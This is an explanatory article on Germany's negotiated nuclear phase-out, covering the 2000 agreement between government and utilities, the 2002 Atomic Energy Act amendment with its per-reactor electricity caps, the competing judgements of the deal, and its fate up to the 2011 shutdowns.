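# Germany's negotiated nuclear phase-out: the 2000 agreement with the utilities and the 2002 Atomic Energy Act amendment

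## What the government and the utilities agreed, and how the limits worked

In the Atomkonsens ("nuclear consensus"), Germany's federal government and nuclear utilities agreed on how the country would stop using nuclear power. Negotiators initialled the agreement on 14 June 2000, and Chancellor Gerhard Schröder and the heads of the companies signed it on 11 June 2001. It capped the electricity that each existing reactor could still produce. An amendment to the Atomic Energy Act, dated 22 April 2002, made the caps binding and ruled out new nuclear plants. The last German reactors shut down in April 2023, by then under different rules. The agreement is an example of negotiated restraint, in which a government agrees on the terms of a limit on a technology with the firms that use it and then puts those terms into law.

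### The dispute and the talks

The Atomic Energy Act of 1959 counted the promotion of nuclear energy among its purposes. By the 1980s that aim had lost much of its political support, and the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 reduced it further. In December 1986 the Social Democrats, then in opposition, introduced a phase-out bill in which they called the risks of nuclear power unacceptable in the long run (Deutscher Bundestag, *Gesetz zur Beendigung der energiewirtschaftlichen Nutzung der Kernenergie*, 1986), but they lacked the votes to pass it. In *Das Ende der Blockade*, the anti-nuclear campaigner Jochen Stay dates the first consensus talks to 1992, when Schröder, then premier of Lower Saxony, began them with his energy adviser Werner Müller.

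In September 1998 the Social Democrats and the Greens won the federal election. Schröder became chancellor, Müller economics minister, and Jürgen Trittin, a Green, environment minister. The coalition wanted to end nuclear power, but the reactors' operating licences had no end date and the constitution protected the owners' position. The coalition's later bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur geordneten Beendigung der Kernenergienutzung* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2001), describes this legal difficulty in its attached reasons. The Federal Constitutional Court had ruled in 1978 that the basic decision for or against nuclear power lay with the legislature. Parliament could therefore end it, provided that the burden on the owners stayed proportionate. The government chose to seek such terms through negotiation, partly to keep compensation claims out of the courts.

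The talks took a year and a half. The coalition entered the decisive phase asking for a limit of 30 calendar years per reactor. The utilities wanted 35 years at full load, or about 40 calendar years with normal outages. They settled on 32 years, but the way the limit was formulated made it less strict than that number suggests.

Four companies initialled the text in 2000: VEBA, VIAG, RWE and Energie Baden-Württemberg (EnBW). Frank-Walter Steinmeier, the head of the Chancellery, initialled it for the government, together with state secretaries from the environment and economics ministries. VEBA and VIAG then merged to form E.ON. E.ON, RWE, EnBW and HEW, the Hamburg utility that later became part of Vattenfall, signed the agreement in 2001, according to the trade journal Nuclear Engineering International. Some part-owners of reactors did not take part in the negotiations. In the reasons for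 its bill, the coalition argued that the large majority of owners had agreed and that there was no reason to treat the rest differently.

### How the cap worked

The agreement, which the federal government published in full (Bundesregierung, 2000), limited how much electricity each reactor could still produce instead of fixing its closing date. This limit, called the residual quantity (*Reststrommenge*), covered net production from 1 January 2000. Once a reactor had produced that amount, its right to operate ended.

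To work out the quantity, the negotiators took a standard lifetime (*Regellaufzeit*) of 32 calendar years from the start of commercial operation and counted, to the day, how much of it the reactor had left at the beginning of 2000. They then took its reference quantity, which is the average of its five best years of output between 1990 and 1999, and raised it by 5.5 per cent. Their grounds for the increase were that operators would go on improving their plants, that some reactors would get uprates, and that market liberalisation had changed how much capacity had to stand in reserve for the grid. The cap is the product:

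residual quantity = reference quantity × 1.055 × years left of the 32

The 19 working reactors had a combined reference quantity of 160.99 terawatt-hours a year (one TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours). Raising this by 5.5 per cent gives the assumed output of 169.8 TWh a year. The reactors' caps add up to 2,516 TWh, enough for about 14.8 more years on average at that rate.

The annexes, the Bundesumweltministerium's *Reststrommengen (netto) für die einzelnen KKW* (2000), list the cap for each reactor. The starting dates below come from the 2001 bill, and the dates in the third column are 32 years later.

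| Reactor | Commercial start | 32 years end | Residual quantity (TWh) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obrigheim | Apr 1969 | Apr 2001 | 8.70 |
| Stade | May 1972 | May 2004 | 23.18 |
| Biblis A | Feb 1975 | Feb 2007 | 62.00 |
| Neckarwestheim 1 | Dec 1976 | Dec 2008 | 57.35 |
| Biblis B | Jan 1977 | Jan 2009 | 81.46 |
| Brunsbüttel | Feb 1977 | Feb 2009 | 47.67 |
| Isar 1 | Mar 1979 | Mar 2011 | 78.35 |
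| Unterweser | Sep 1979 | Sep 2011 | 117.98 |
| Philippsburg 1 | Mar 1980 | Mar 2012 | 87.14 |
| Grafenrheinfeld | Jun 1982 | Jun 2014 | 150.03 |
| Krümmel | Mar 1984 | Mar 2016 | 158.22 |
| Gundremmingen B | Jul 1984 | Jul 2016 | 160.92 |
| Gundremmingen C | Jan 1985 | Jan 2017 | 168.35 |
| Grohnde | Feb 1985 | Feb 2017 | 200.90 |
| Philippsburg 2 | Apr 1985 | Apr 2017 | 198.61 |
| Brokdorf | Dec 1986 | Dec 2018 | 217.88 |
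| Isar 2 | Apr 1988 | Apr 2020 | 231.21 |
| Emsland | Jun 1988 | Jun 2020 | 230.07 |
| Neckarwestheim 2 | Apr 1989 | Apr 2021 | 236.04 |

Obrigheim, the oldest plant, was an exception. Its 32 years would have run out in spring 2001, but the parties gave it a transition period until the end of 2002.

A reactor's closing date depended on how quickly it used up its cap, not on the date in the third column. Suppose a reactor has a reference quantity of 10 TWh and 10 years left. Its cap is 10 × 1.055 × 10, or 105.5 TWh. If it produces 10.55 TWh every year, it reaches the cap after ten years. If it produces only 9 TWh a year, because of long repairs or weak demand, it can run for about 11.7 years, and a year in which it produces nothing uses none of the cap.

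To use up its allowance within 32 years, a reactor had to consistently beat the average of its own five best years by 5.5 per cent. Most would fall short and run somewhat longer. Without the 5.5 per cent increase, the caps would have been about 131 TWh lower in total, more than half of Emsland's allowance. Although closing dates could shift, the total was fixed, so the public knew how much more nuclear electricity, and roughly how much more spent fuel, the existing plants would produce.

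Because the limits applied to output, the agreement required the companies to report each reactor's production every month to the Federal Office for Radiation Protection. The 2001 bill also required an approved and calibrated meter at each plant, with a yearly inspection by an independent expert body and a yearly audit of the output figures by an accountant. The Office was to publish the remaining quantities in the Federal Gazette, normally once a year and monthly for any reactor with less than six months left to run.

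### Transfers and the Mülheim-Kärlich allowance

Companies could transfer all or part of a reactor's residual quantity to another reactor, whether their own or another company's. They had to notify the Office but did not need a permit. Both sides expected companies to transfer quantities to the more economical plants, so under the agreement transfers should go from older reactors to newer ones and from smaller to larger. A transfer from a newer reactor to an older one needed the consent of both sides in a joint monitoring group, unless the newer reactor closed at the same time.

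The coalition simplified this in the bill by making age the only criterion. The receiving reactor had to have started commercial operation later than the donor reactor. Transfers to an older reactor needed approval from the environment ministry, in agreement with the Chancellery and the economics ministry. The bill kept the exception for donor reactors that closed permanently. The coalition justified the age rule on safety grounds, since without it a company might have found it profitable to keep an old plant running on a new plant's quantity.

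Transfers between reactors did not change the total amount of electricity they could generate. If an old reactor closed with 20 TWh of its allowance unused, a newer one producing 10 TWh a year could run two years longer. But transfers made it even harder to predict when each reactor would close, especially the last one.

The largest block of transferable electricity, 107.25 TWh, came from RWE's reactor at Mülheim-Kärlich in Rhineland-Palatinate, which had stood idle since 1988 after a court struck down its licence. RWE was still seeking a new licence and suing the state for damages. In the agreement, RWE withdrew both the application and the lawsuit, and the parties declared all claims arising from the licensing procedure and the standstill settled. In return, RWE received the 107.25 TWh to use in other reactors, which brought the overall total to 2,623.3 TWh.

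This allowance is equal to about nine and a half years of output from Emsland at the rate assumed in its cap, or between seven and eight months of output from the whole fleet. The bill restricted RWE to using it at Emsland, Neckarwestheim 2, Isar 2, Brokdorf and the two Gundremmingen units, except that at most 21.45 TWh, a fifth of the total, could go to the older Biblis B. This is the only part of the agreement in which the government settled a specific legal claim by allowing a fixed amount of generation.

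### What the state promised

The companies wanted to run their reactors without interference for the time that remained, and most of the government's promises addressed this. The government guaranteed each plant undisturbed operation as long as it met the legal requirements. It also promised not to initiate changes to the safety standard or the "safety philosophy" behind it, or to initiate one-sided measures that discriminated against nuclear power, including through tax law. The one agreed exception was a tenfold increase, to 5 billion marks (about €2.5 billion), in the financial cover that operators had to hold against accidents.

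At the signing in 2001, RWE's chief executive, Dietmar Kuhnt, said the industry aimed to use nuclear energy "for as long as possible without any political interference", Nuclear Engineering International reported. The federal government's promises did not quite guarantee this, because it had undertaken only not to initiate changes itself. The federal states, which handle licensing and supervision under federal oversight, were not parties to the agreement. Some of them had made it difficult to restart reactors even after routine maintenance, and Nuclear Engineering International judged in 2000 that the deal would succeed only if they became more conciliatory.

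The agreement also partly covered safety standards. The companies accepted a full safety review of each plant every ten years. Most plants had already begun such reviews, partly because licence conditions required them and partly voluntarily. An operator could skip a review if it committed to closing the plant within three years of the review's due date. A separate annex covered Biblis A, where the regulator in the state of Hesse had ordered safety retrofits in March 1991. Some were still outstanding. The environment ministry repeated that several more years of operation would require retrofits and a proper emergency system, but it also offered RWE a way to a smaller programme. If RWE permanently fixed the reactor's remaining output and agreed not to transfer any more to it, a decision would follow within three months on retrofits that ensured safe operation and were "in reasonable proportion"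 to the remaining use. The 1991 orders would be amended to match.

### Waste and the monitoring group

Much of the agreement concerns spent fuel. Operators had to prove that they had made provision for their waste, and protesters opposed every shipment. A reactor whose fuel could not leave the site might therefore have to stop long before it reached its cap.

The companies therefore undertook to build interim stores at or near their plants as quickly as possible, within five years at most. Until these opened, they could continue shipping fuel to the central stores at Gorleben and Ahaus. Deliveries to reprocessing plants abroad, where spent fuel is separated into reusable material and waste, were to end on 1 July 2005, after which direct disposal would be the only route. The proof of provision would be based on interim storage, so no operator had to wait for a final repository. The coalition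 parties pointed out in the reasons for their bill that on-site stores were in the companies' own interest, because a plant with its own store no longer depended on transports. The companies put the cost at about 50 million marks per store.

At Gorleben in Lower Saxony, where the state had been exploring a salt dome as a possible repository since 1979, work was to pause for between three and ten years. In its declaration, the government accepted that the geological findings so far did not rule the site out, but listed doubts that further digging could not resolve, among them gas formation in dense salt and the growing international demand that waste should be retrievable. It also stated that the pause did not mean giving up the site, and promised to protect it legally in the meantime. The companies agreed in turn not to ask for their advance payments back.

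The parties set up a monitoring group of three company and three government representatives, chaired by the head of the Chancellery. It was to meet about once a year to assess how the agreement was being carried out. The group could call on outside experts, but parliament, the states and environmental groups had no seats on it.

### What the companies did and did not concede

In the agreement, the companies "respect" the government's decision to end nuclear power in an orderly way, "notwithstanding" the two sides' continuing differences, but they do not endorse it. They conceded even less on new plants, only "tak[ing] note" that the government intends to ban them by law. They gave up little by doing so, since by the coalition's own account nobody had built a new nuclear plant in Germany for over ten years or had concrete plans to build one in the next ten to twenty.

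The compensation clause for the caps is weaker than a waiver, because both sides only "assume" that the agreement and its implementation will not lead to compensation claims between them. Other parts of the agreement do contain waivers. RWE's claims over Mülheim-Kärlich are settled, and the companies declare that they will not assert certain repayment claims over the repository projects. The shared expectation about the caps was also conditional, because the companies entered the agreement on the basis that the new law would carry out its contents. The agreement did not specify what would follow if a later parliament legislated something else.

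### From agreement to law

The Greens had to accept a slower exit than many members wanted. Their party congress backed the government's course on 23 June 2000 with 64.4 per cent, a margin the monthly Blätter described as surprisingly clear in *Vereinbarung zwischen der Bundesregierung und den Energieversorgungsunternehmen vom 14. Juni 2000* (2000). The environment ministry then drafted the law. The agreement required the government to discuss the draft with the companies before it went to cabinet.

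The coalition parties introduced the bill in the Bundestag, the lower house, on 11 September 2001, and the government submitted an identical one that autumn. The environment committee questioned experts on 5 November, as recorded in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Öffentliche Anhörung zum Gesetzentwurf der Fraktionen SPD und BÜNDNIS 90/DIE GRÜNEN* (2001). The opposition criticised the bill from both sides. In a motion printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, the liberal FDP held that many of those experts had raised well-founded objections to the bill. The left-wing PDS objected to letting reactors run at all, and in its motion, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entschließungsantrag der Fraktion der PDS* (2001), it called their continued operation a violation of the right to life.

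The Bundestag passed the bill in December 2001. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the states, could not veto it. Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and Hesse called for the bill to go to the Mediation Committee, where the two chambers negotiate changes, but the Bundesrat rejected this on 1 February 2002, according to the Federal Ministry for the Environment's *Last hurdle taken for Act on phasing out nuclear power* (2002). The law appeared in the Federal Law Gazette on 26 April, the sixteenth anniversary of Chernobyl, and took effect the next day.

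The 2002 amendment changed the purpose of the Atomic Energy Act from promoting nuclear power to ending its commercial use in an orderly way and ensuring orderly operation until then. Authorities could no longer license new commercial reactors or reprocessing plants, though they could still approve modifications to existing ones, and research remained unrestricted. An annex to the Act set out the caps. A company that ran a reactor beyond its cap would be operating without a licence, which is a criminal offence. The amendment also made the safety reviews, the on-site stores and the end of reprocessing deliveries legal duties, and raised the liability cover to €2.5 billion (Federal Ministry for the Environment, *New Atomic Energy Act enters into force*, 2002).

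The promises on taxes and safety rules had no counterpart in the bill. They remained political commitments by the government that had made them.

The agreement also made the law easier to defend legally, because companies that had initialled the figures would find it hard to call them ruinous. The coalition argued that the caps respected property rights because 32 years allowed owners to recover their investment and earn a reasonable profit. As evidence, it cited the negotiations, which both sides thought had produced a commercially acceptable result.

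In its stated reasons for the law, the coalition also rejected any later review of the law's effects, saying that a review would contradict the idea of a "factually irreversible" exit. The law did not make the exit irreversible, since a later Bundestag could change the caps by an ordinary majority. The opposition had already announced that it would undo the phase-out.

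## Three judgements of the bargain: a workable exit, a shield for the industry, a costly mistake

Whether the agreement was a good bargain depends on what would have happened without it. Supporters compared it with a law imposed on the companies by parliament. Anti-nuclear critics compared it with a quick exit, or with the closures that a more competitive power market would have caused. Christian Democrats and some economists compared it with keeping the reactors running.

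### A workable exit

Three of the 19 reactors stood in Schleswig-Holstein, whose state government had been calling for an exit since 1988. Its report to the state parliament, *Auswirkungen der Vereinbarung über den Ausstieg aus der Atomenergie auf die Energiepolitik* (Landesregierung Schleswig-Holstein, 2000), explains why it backed the deal. Under existing law, authorities could close a reactor only if they found a safety deficit. Ending nuclear power therefore required a new law, and without the companies' consent that law would have faced the threat of litigation for years.

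The deal removed that threat. It also ended RWE's claim for damages against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate over Mülheim-Kärlich, which the Schleswig-Holstein government thought could have been ruinous. That government regarded the exact size of the caps as secondary and cared most that the industry, which still believed in nuclear power, had accepted that most people no longer wanted it. In a survey in early 2000, 41 per cent answered "yes" and 35 per cent "rather yes" when asked whether Germany should leave nuclear power as quickly as possible.

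The legal risk was large. During the talks, Böhringer and Vögele (1999) estimated the cost of a phase-out to the companies in *Volllastjahre versus Kalenderjahre*, written for the economic research institute ZEW. The companies were asking for 40 full-load years per reactor, while the Greens wanted a limit of 25 to 30 calendar years. A full-load year is a year's output at full power, so a reactor that runs 87.5 per cent of the time needs about 46 calendar years to complete 40 full-load years. Compared with the companies' demand, a limit of 30 calendar years would have cost them 28.8 billion marks (about €15 billion) and closed the last reactor in 2019. A limit of 30 full-load years would have cost them 15.1 billion marks and closed the last reactors in 2023. Böhringer and Vögele noted that companies could base compensation claims on such costs, but described their figures as closer to an upper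 limit because critics of nuclear power thought 40 full-load years too long.

So the companies could threaten to sue for billions. The government's leverage came mostly from day-to-day administration. Spent fuel could not leave a site without a transport permit, and shipments to the central stores had stopped. The agreement records that both sides expected the permit procedures for shipments to reprocessing plants to be finished by summer 2000. The government could also have taxed uranium or demanded stricter proof that operators had somewhere to put their waste. Otto Majewski, who headed both the utility Bayernwerk and the industry association, conceded the day after the deal that the coalition could have done the reactors lasting harm. The anti-nuclear campaigner Stay (2000) quoted the remark in *Strahlendes Ende* and called it the most honest comment anyone had made.

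Counting output instead of years made this threat much weaker. As Böhringer and Vögele explained, a reactor idled for lack of a transport permit permanently loses that time only under a calendar limit. The final formula combined both methods. The 32 years ran from the start of commercial operation, so past stoppages counted against the owner but future ones did not. Brunsbüttel, for example, had run at only 57 per cent of its potential up to 1999. A limit of 26 full-load years would have let it run until 2014. By the Schleswig-Holstein government's reckoning, the cap it received allowed 7.1 years of uninterrupted full load, enough to last until about 2007.

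Competition in the newly liberalised power market made it easier for the companies to agree. Prices were falling, Europe had too many power stations, and small reactors with large workforces were struggling to cover their costs. A company that expected to close such a plant soon lost little by accepting a cap on it, and could transfer any unused allowance to a better plant. But the companies' interests differed. Böhringer and Vögele calculated that a limit of 30 calendar years would have cost the Hamburg utility HEW 1.4 pfennigs for every kilowatt-hour it sold over 20 years, but RWE only 0.6. With 30 full-load years the gap shrank to 0.6 against 0.3, which made an output-based limit easier for the companies to agree on among themselves.

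Majewski said that the industry had achieved its stated aim of continuing to use the reactors on acceptable economic terms. RWE's chief executive, Dietmar Kuhnt, who wanted to run them without political interference, urged the opposition to support the compromise. His request made sense because undisturbed operation was worth much less to RWE if the next government could reopen the question.

The best reply to the supporters is that the government may have conceded too much to avoid lawsuits. The Schleswig-Holstein government thought a faster exit was desirable and legally possible, and it reported that respected legal experts had considered even a limit below 30 years safe in court. Allowing each reactor two years less would have lowered the caps by about 340 TWh. Nobody can say how a court would have ruled, so nobody can tell whether the government gained anything by conceding those 340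 TWh. The agreement also bound only its parties. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Christian Democrats (CDU), who had not signed it, said at the time of the signing that they would reverse the decision if they won the 2002 election. But a law that the coalition imposed on the companies and successfully defended in court would have been just as open to reversal.

### A shield for the industry

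Stay thought the companies had got everything they wanted in return for symbolic concessions. They gave up new reactors that they had no plans to build and accepted that their plants would not run for ever, which had never been in question. In return, the state guaranteed undisturbed operation, froze safety standards and ruled out a tax on uranium. Stay regarded the waste rules as the worst concession. Until then, authorities could at least in theory have withdrawn a reactor's licence because nobody had a plan for its waste, without owing the owner compensation. The government gave up this option by accepting storage halls next to the reactors as sufficient proof that the waste was provided for.

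He also criticised the calculation behind the "32 years". It left out trial operation, which lasted up to a year and a half at some plants. It used each reactor's five best years, then added 5.5 per cent and the Mülheim-Kärlich allowance. By his count, the caps would last almost 35 years, which he said was exactly what the companies had demanded at the outset.

The estimate of almost 35 years is reasonable. It assumes that the fleet would produce about 147 TWh a year, 9 per cent less than its reference quantity, and reactors do have worse years than their best five. But the comparison with the companies' demand is wrong, because they had asked for 35 years at full load, which is about 40 calendar years. Böhringer and Vögele listed how many full-load years each reactor had already used. Adding what the caps still allowed gives totals of roughly 20 full-load years for Brunsbüttel, 26 for Krümmel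 and 29 for Brokdorf.

Many Greens shared Stay's objections, and even the 64.4 per cent who backed the government's course at the party congress had reservations. In their resolution, printed in Blätter's *Ausstieg aus der Atomenergie* (2000), the delegates said that under the given conditions the deal seemed to be the only way to get any time limit. They found it "problematic" that the deal contained no definite end date and closed no reactor before the 2002 election. In April Kerstin Müller, who led the party in the Bundestag, had still insisted that the last reactor would close within 18 years.

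In the same resolution, the delegates called for a tax on nuclear fuel, so that uranium would be taxed like oil and gas, and for stricter safety rules whenever new findings required them. Both demands were hard to reconcile with what the government had just promised the companies. The delegates also announced that the party would keep joining the protests at Gorleben and Ahaus.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of whether the cap restrained output. At the output rate assumed in the caps, the fleet produces 169.8 TWh a year, so the companies gave up that much electricity for each further year of operation they lost. The table is a calculation from these figures, not an estimate from the time.

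| Reactor lifetimes without the deal | Output forgone (TWh) | Share of what the reactors could have produced from 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 35 calendar years | 510 | 17% |
| 40 years, but the six smallest reactors close after 32 | 1,090 | 30% |
| 40 calendar years | 1,360 | 35% |
| 46 calendar years (the companies' demand in 1999) | 2,380 | 49% |

Counting RWE's allowance for Mülheim-Kärlich lowers each figure by 107 TWh. In the 40-year case, that leaves about 1,250 TWh, still about a third of what the reactors could have produced.

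Experts at the time disagreed about which row was realistic. Fleischer, Grünwald and colleagues (2000), in *Elemente einer Strategie für eine nachhaltige Energieversorgung*, summarised a comparison of 14 exit studies for the Bundestag's technology assessment office. Several of the newer studies assumed that without an exit the reactors would run for 40 or 45 years. A study for the Green group on Stuttgart's city council assumed only 30 to 33 years, and a Wuppertal Institute study assumed something similar. If those two studies were right, the cap took almost nothing from the companies. The 40-year assumption seems safer, since the companies wanted at least that much and are unlikely to have bargained for a year and a half over electricity they never meant to produce.

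Stay's argument about the market is stronger for the small, old plants. He expected falling prices to be the reason for any reactor closure before the 2002 election. Environment minister Jürgen Trittin had joked that Stade and Obrigheim were still running only "because I am minister", meaning that the companies were keeping them as bargaining chips. In October 2000 E.ON announced that it would close Stade in 2003, and the Schleswig-Holstein government welcomed this as the start of the exit. The cap did not force the closure, since Stade had not reached the end of its 32 years. The deal probably still sped it up, because E.ON no longer needed Stade as a bargaining chip and could use the rest of its allowance elsewhere. However, Stade and Obrigheim together held only 32 of the 2,516 TWh, and companies could transfer unused allowances between reactors.

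The Financial Times Deutschland, which Stay quoted, predicted that the newer reactors could run almost until the middle of the century. A few of them could have, but only if older ones had closed early and passed on their allowances, because the total allowance was fixed.

Stay somewhat overstated his case on safety, since the federal government had promised only that it would not initiate stricter standards. The Schleswig-Holstein government, which supervised three reactors, thought the new legal duty to carry out a full review every ten years strengthened its position as a regulator. Still, the federal government made a real concession by promising not to propose stricter rules for about two decades, because the risks of nuclear power were the whole reason for the exit.

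### A costly mistake

The Christian Democrats and many economists objected more to the bargain's aim than to its details. Existing reactors are cheap to run and emit almost no carbon dioxide. If one closed early in Germany, coal or gas was likely to replace its electricity. In March 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the Christian Democrat who heads the European Commission, called the turn away from nuclear power a strategic mistake for Europe, according to Pluta's *Why the call for a return to nuclear energy is nonsense*.

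Before the deal, economists had estimated the extra cost of closing every reactor by 2005. Three estimates, in a comparison summarised by Fleischer and colleagues, were 40.5, 48 and 71 billion marks after discounting. Estimates of the additional carbon dioxide emissions peaked at between 71 and 104 million tonnes a year. The studies contradicted each other on the wider economic effects. One, which combined the exit with Germany's climate targets, found national output 0.6 per cent lower in 2010 and 170,000 fewer jobs. Another, on similar assumptions, found output 0.4 to 0.8 per cent higher in 2005 and up to 60,000 more jobs. The first used a model in which supply drives the economy, so building replacement power stations appears as a burden. The second used a model driven by demand, which counts the same construction as a stimulus.

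Fleischer and colleagues concluded that no single verdict was possible. Most of the studies tested an exit by 2005, far faster than the one the government had just negotiated. The study that found the job losses also looked at closing reactors after 25 or 35 years of operation, and found that this would do less damage.

Later researchers could study actual closures. The best-known study, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020), covers the ten reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017, after the Fukushima accident. Using hourly data for demand, weather, fuel prices and power station output, the three economists trained a machine-learning model to predict each station's hourly output with and without the closures. The difference showed which stations replaced the lost nuclear power, and from this they calculated fuel costs, carbon emissions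 and the air pollution around each station.

Coal-fired stations and net imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output. Germany's net exports still rose, from 3.5 TWh in 2010 to 33.5 TWh in 2017, but the finding is that they would have risen further with the reactors running. In the working paper, Jarvis and colleagues put the cost to society at about 12 billion dollars a year. The published version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), under the same title, gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. In both, most of the cost comes from early deaths from fossil-fuel air pollution. The working paper's figure was about 1,100 additional deaths a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. Jarvis and colleagues argue that lower accident risk and less waste outweigh these costs only for someone who greatly overestimates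 the danger of an accident.

*The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues, 2026), from the campaign group WePlanet and the Anthropocene Institute, gives a newer and larger estimate. It assumes that nuclear output would have stayed at its 2010 level of 132.9 TWh a year until March 2026. Subtracting actual output gives 1,086 TWh of lost electricity. The paper also assumes that coal replaced 98 per cent of this electricity until 2023, and that gas took a growing share after that. The resulting estimate is 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 24,500 premature deaths, or about 1,600 a year.

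This is best read as an upper estimate. It assumes constant output, so the whole 2010 fleet keeps running, including Biblis A, which would have been 51 years old by 2026, about the age at which it would have had to close even under the companies' 1999 demand. Núñez-Mujica and colleagues also assign almost all of the gap to German coal, whereas Jarvis and colleagues found that imports covered a substantial part of it.

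Neither study measures the effects of the 2000 deal. Both start with the closures of 2011, which followed a different law, and compare them with a scenario in which Germany never phases out nuclear power. Of the eight reactors that closed in 2011, seven would have completed their 32 years by March 2012 and the eighth, Krümmel, in 2016. Most of them would also have closed within some years under the original caps, although some could have run longer. The studies are still relevant to the aim that the deal and the later law shared. They suggest that closing a working reactor while coal-fired stations can still replace its output leads to deaths, and this would have applied to closures under the caps as well.

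*Germany's Nuclear Phase Out*, a survey of the effects of the first closures up to 2013, questions the scale of the cost. It describes the impact as modest, with a small effect on electricity prices, a lower export surplus and slightly more generation from both fossil fuels and renewables. This is compatible with Jarvis and colleagues, who find that most of the cost comes from harm to people's lungs, not from electricity prices.

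In *Atomwende? Ja, bitte!*, Präger, Brunnengräber and von Hirschhausen (2023) give the other, more fundamental reply. They argue that leaving nuclear power was a condition for the growth of renewables, because money spent on nuclear power commits a country to it and holds back the alternatives. Germany also has to dispose of 10,500 tonnes of highly radioactive material, now spread over 16 interim stores, and does not expect to choose a site before 2046. In their view, people will trust the search for a site only if the state has stopped producing more waste. Finally, they warn that any reactor can become a target in war, as the fighting around Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine has shown.

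The disagreement is mainly about what would have happened to wind and solar power without the exit. Jarvis and colleagues subtract wind and solar output from demand before they model the other power stations, so that output is the same with and without the closures. If the exit is part of the reason Germany built so much wind and solar power, as Präger and colleagues believe, the comparison leaves out the main benefit. But Präger and colleagues do not estimate how much renewable capacity resulted from the exit, so their argument cannot be weighed against the estimated cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

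Defenders of the exit also cite the cost of nuclear power. The Green-aligned Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The Clear Benefits of Phasing Out Nuclear Power* (2026) calls it by far the most expensive way to generate electricity and puts the cost of waste disposal at around €170 billion by 2100. Pluta likewise told von der Leyen in reply that a return to nuclear power would raise electricity prices. These are good arguments against building reactors, but weaker ones against running existing reactors, because the owners had already paid for construction and the reactors had already produced much of the waste.

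Even some supporters of the energy transition accept this distinction. In *Graichen-Satz* (November 2026), Jendrischik agreed with Patrick Graichen, a former state secretary in the economics ministry, that the last three reactors would have supplied cheap electricity, and put the effect on prices at 0.2 to 0.7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

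## Whether the agreement held: closures, reversals and compensation, 2002 to 2026

Only two reactors closed under the caps before a new majority changed them. E.ON shut down Stade on 14 November 2003, and EnBW shut down Obrigheim on 11 May 2005.

Obrigheim, Germany's oldest reactor, ran for roughly its last two years on a generation allowance transferred from another plant. EnBW had asked to move 15 TWh from Neckarwestheim 2, the country's newest reactor, but transfers from newer to older reactors needed the government's approval. In October 2002, weeks after the coalition won re-election, the government instead allowed a transfer of 5.5 TWh from Philippsburg 1. This was its first exception to the rule that allowances should move from older reactors to newer ones.

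### Waiting for the next election

From 2005 Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats, who wanted longer reactor lifetimes, governed with the Social Democrats, who did not. The 2002 amendment therefore stayed in force, and the next chance to change it was the election of September 2009. Several old reactors were on course to reach their generation caps by about then.

The owners of three reactors asked for larger electricity allowances. In September 2006 RWE applied to transfer 30 TWh to Biblis A from the Mülheim-Kärlich allowance or, failing that, from Emsland. EnBW wanted to transfer 46.9 TWh from Neckarwestheim 2 to Neckarwestheim 1, and in March 2007 Vattenfall requested 15 TWh for Brunsbüttel. At the output assumed in the caps, these amounts would have covered about three and a half years of operation at Biblis A, seven at Neckarwestheim 1 and three at Brunsbüttel. That was enough to keep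 all three running past the 2009 federal election, after which a majority more favourable to nuclear power could raise the caps for all reactors.

The environment ministry refused all three requests. It refused those for Biblis A and Brunsbüttel because neither is on the Act's list of reactors that may receive the Mülheim-Kärlich allowance. It refused the one for Neckarwestheim after comparing the two units there and finding the older one less safe. RWE and Vattenfall sued, and on 26 March 2009 the Federal Administrative Court upheld the ministry's reading of the list.

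The companies lost in court, but their reactors avoided closure because a reactor uses none of its cap while idle. Both Biblis units were idle for more than a year from autumn 2006, and Brunsbüttel produced nothing after the summer of 2007. In 2010 E.ON sold RWE the 4.8 TWh remaining from Stade's cap for use at Biblis A. The transfer needed no approval because Stade was the older plant. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016), Biblis A still had 2.2 TWh left in August 2011. Without the transfer from Stade, it would have reached its cap before the Fukushima accident.

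No reactor closed between May 2005 and March 2011. The Greens had complained in 2000 that the deal contained no end date, and their concern proved justified, because a company could keep an old plant until the politics changed. This was not necessarily deliberate; the Federal Constitutional Court later found nothing to suggest that Vattenfall had used the long standstill at Krümmel to undermine the phase-out.

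### The 2010 extension and the fuel tax

The Christian Democrats and the liberal FDP won the 2009 election. Their extension law of 8 December 2010 gave the reactors another 1,804 TWh, almost twice what remained of the original quantities. Reactors gained eight or 14 years depending on their age, about 12 on average. The law kept the agreement's system of electricity quantities and the ban on new plants. As the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Elften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* shows, it added a second column of quantities to the annex, and a reactor's right to run now ended only when it had used up both its original and additional quantities.

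So the agreement did not bind the next government that disliked it, and the companies had no reason to object.

In a separate contract, the government and the companies estimated the profits from the extra years of operation and split them equally, according to *Die Schlussrechnung*. The companies were to pay part of the state's share into a fund for renewable energy and climate protection. From January 2011 they also paid a tax of €145 on each gram of nuclear fuel they loaded.

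A tax on reactor fuel alone is hard to reconcile with the government's promise in 2000 not to single out nuclear power through tax law. The package that introduced the tax had at least given the companies longer reactor lifetimes, but in 2011 parliament withdrew the extensions and kept the tax, which ran until the end of 2016.

The companies got the money back for a reason unrelated to the promise. On 13 April 2017 the Constitutional Court declared the tax void because the constitution lists the kinds of tax that the federal parliament may create, and this one did not fit any of them. A blog commentary, *Second Win For the Nuclear Industry in Germany Shatters Legal Design* (2017), described the ruling as a bar on "inventing" taxes. The law firm Gleiss Lutz, which had represented E.ON in the 2016 case, thought it a more severe correction of parliament than the 2016 judgment. The state repaid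 about €6.3 billion plus interest, more than twice what it later paid in compensation for the faster exit.

### The 2011 law

The Fukushima accident began on 11 March 2011. Within days Merkel's government ordered the seven oldest reactors off the grid for three months, and Krümmel, which was already idle, stayed shut. The government did this without consultation or independent regulatory advice on safety, according to World Nuclear News' *Court backs German utilities' compensation claim* (2016).

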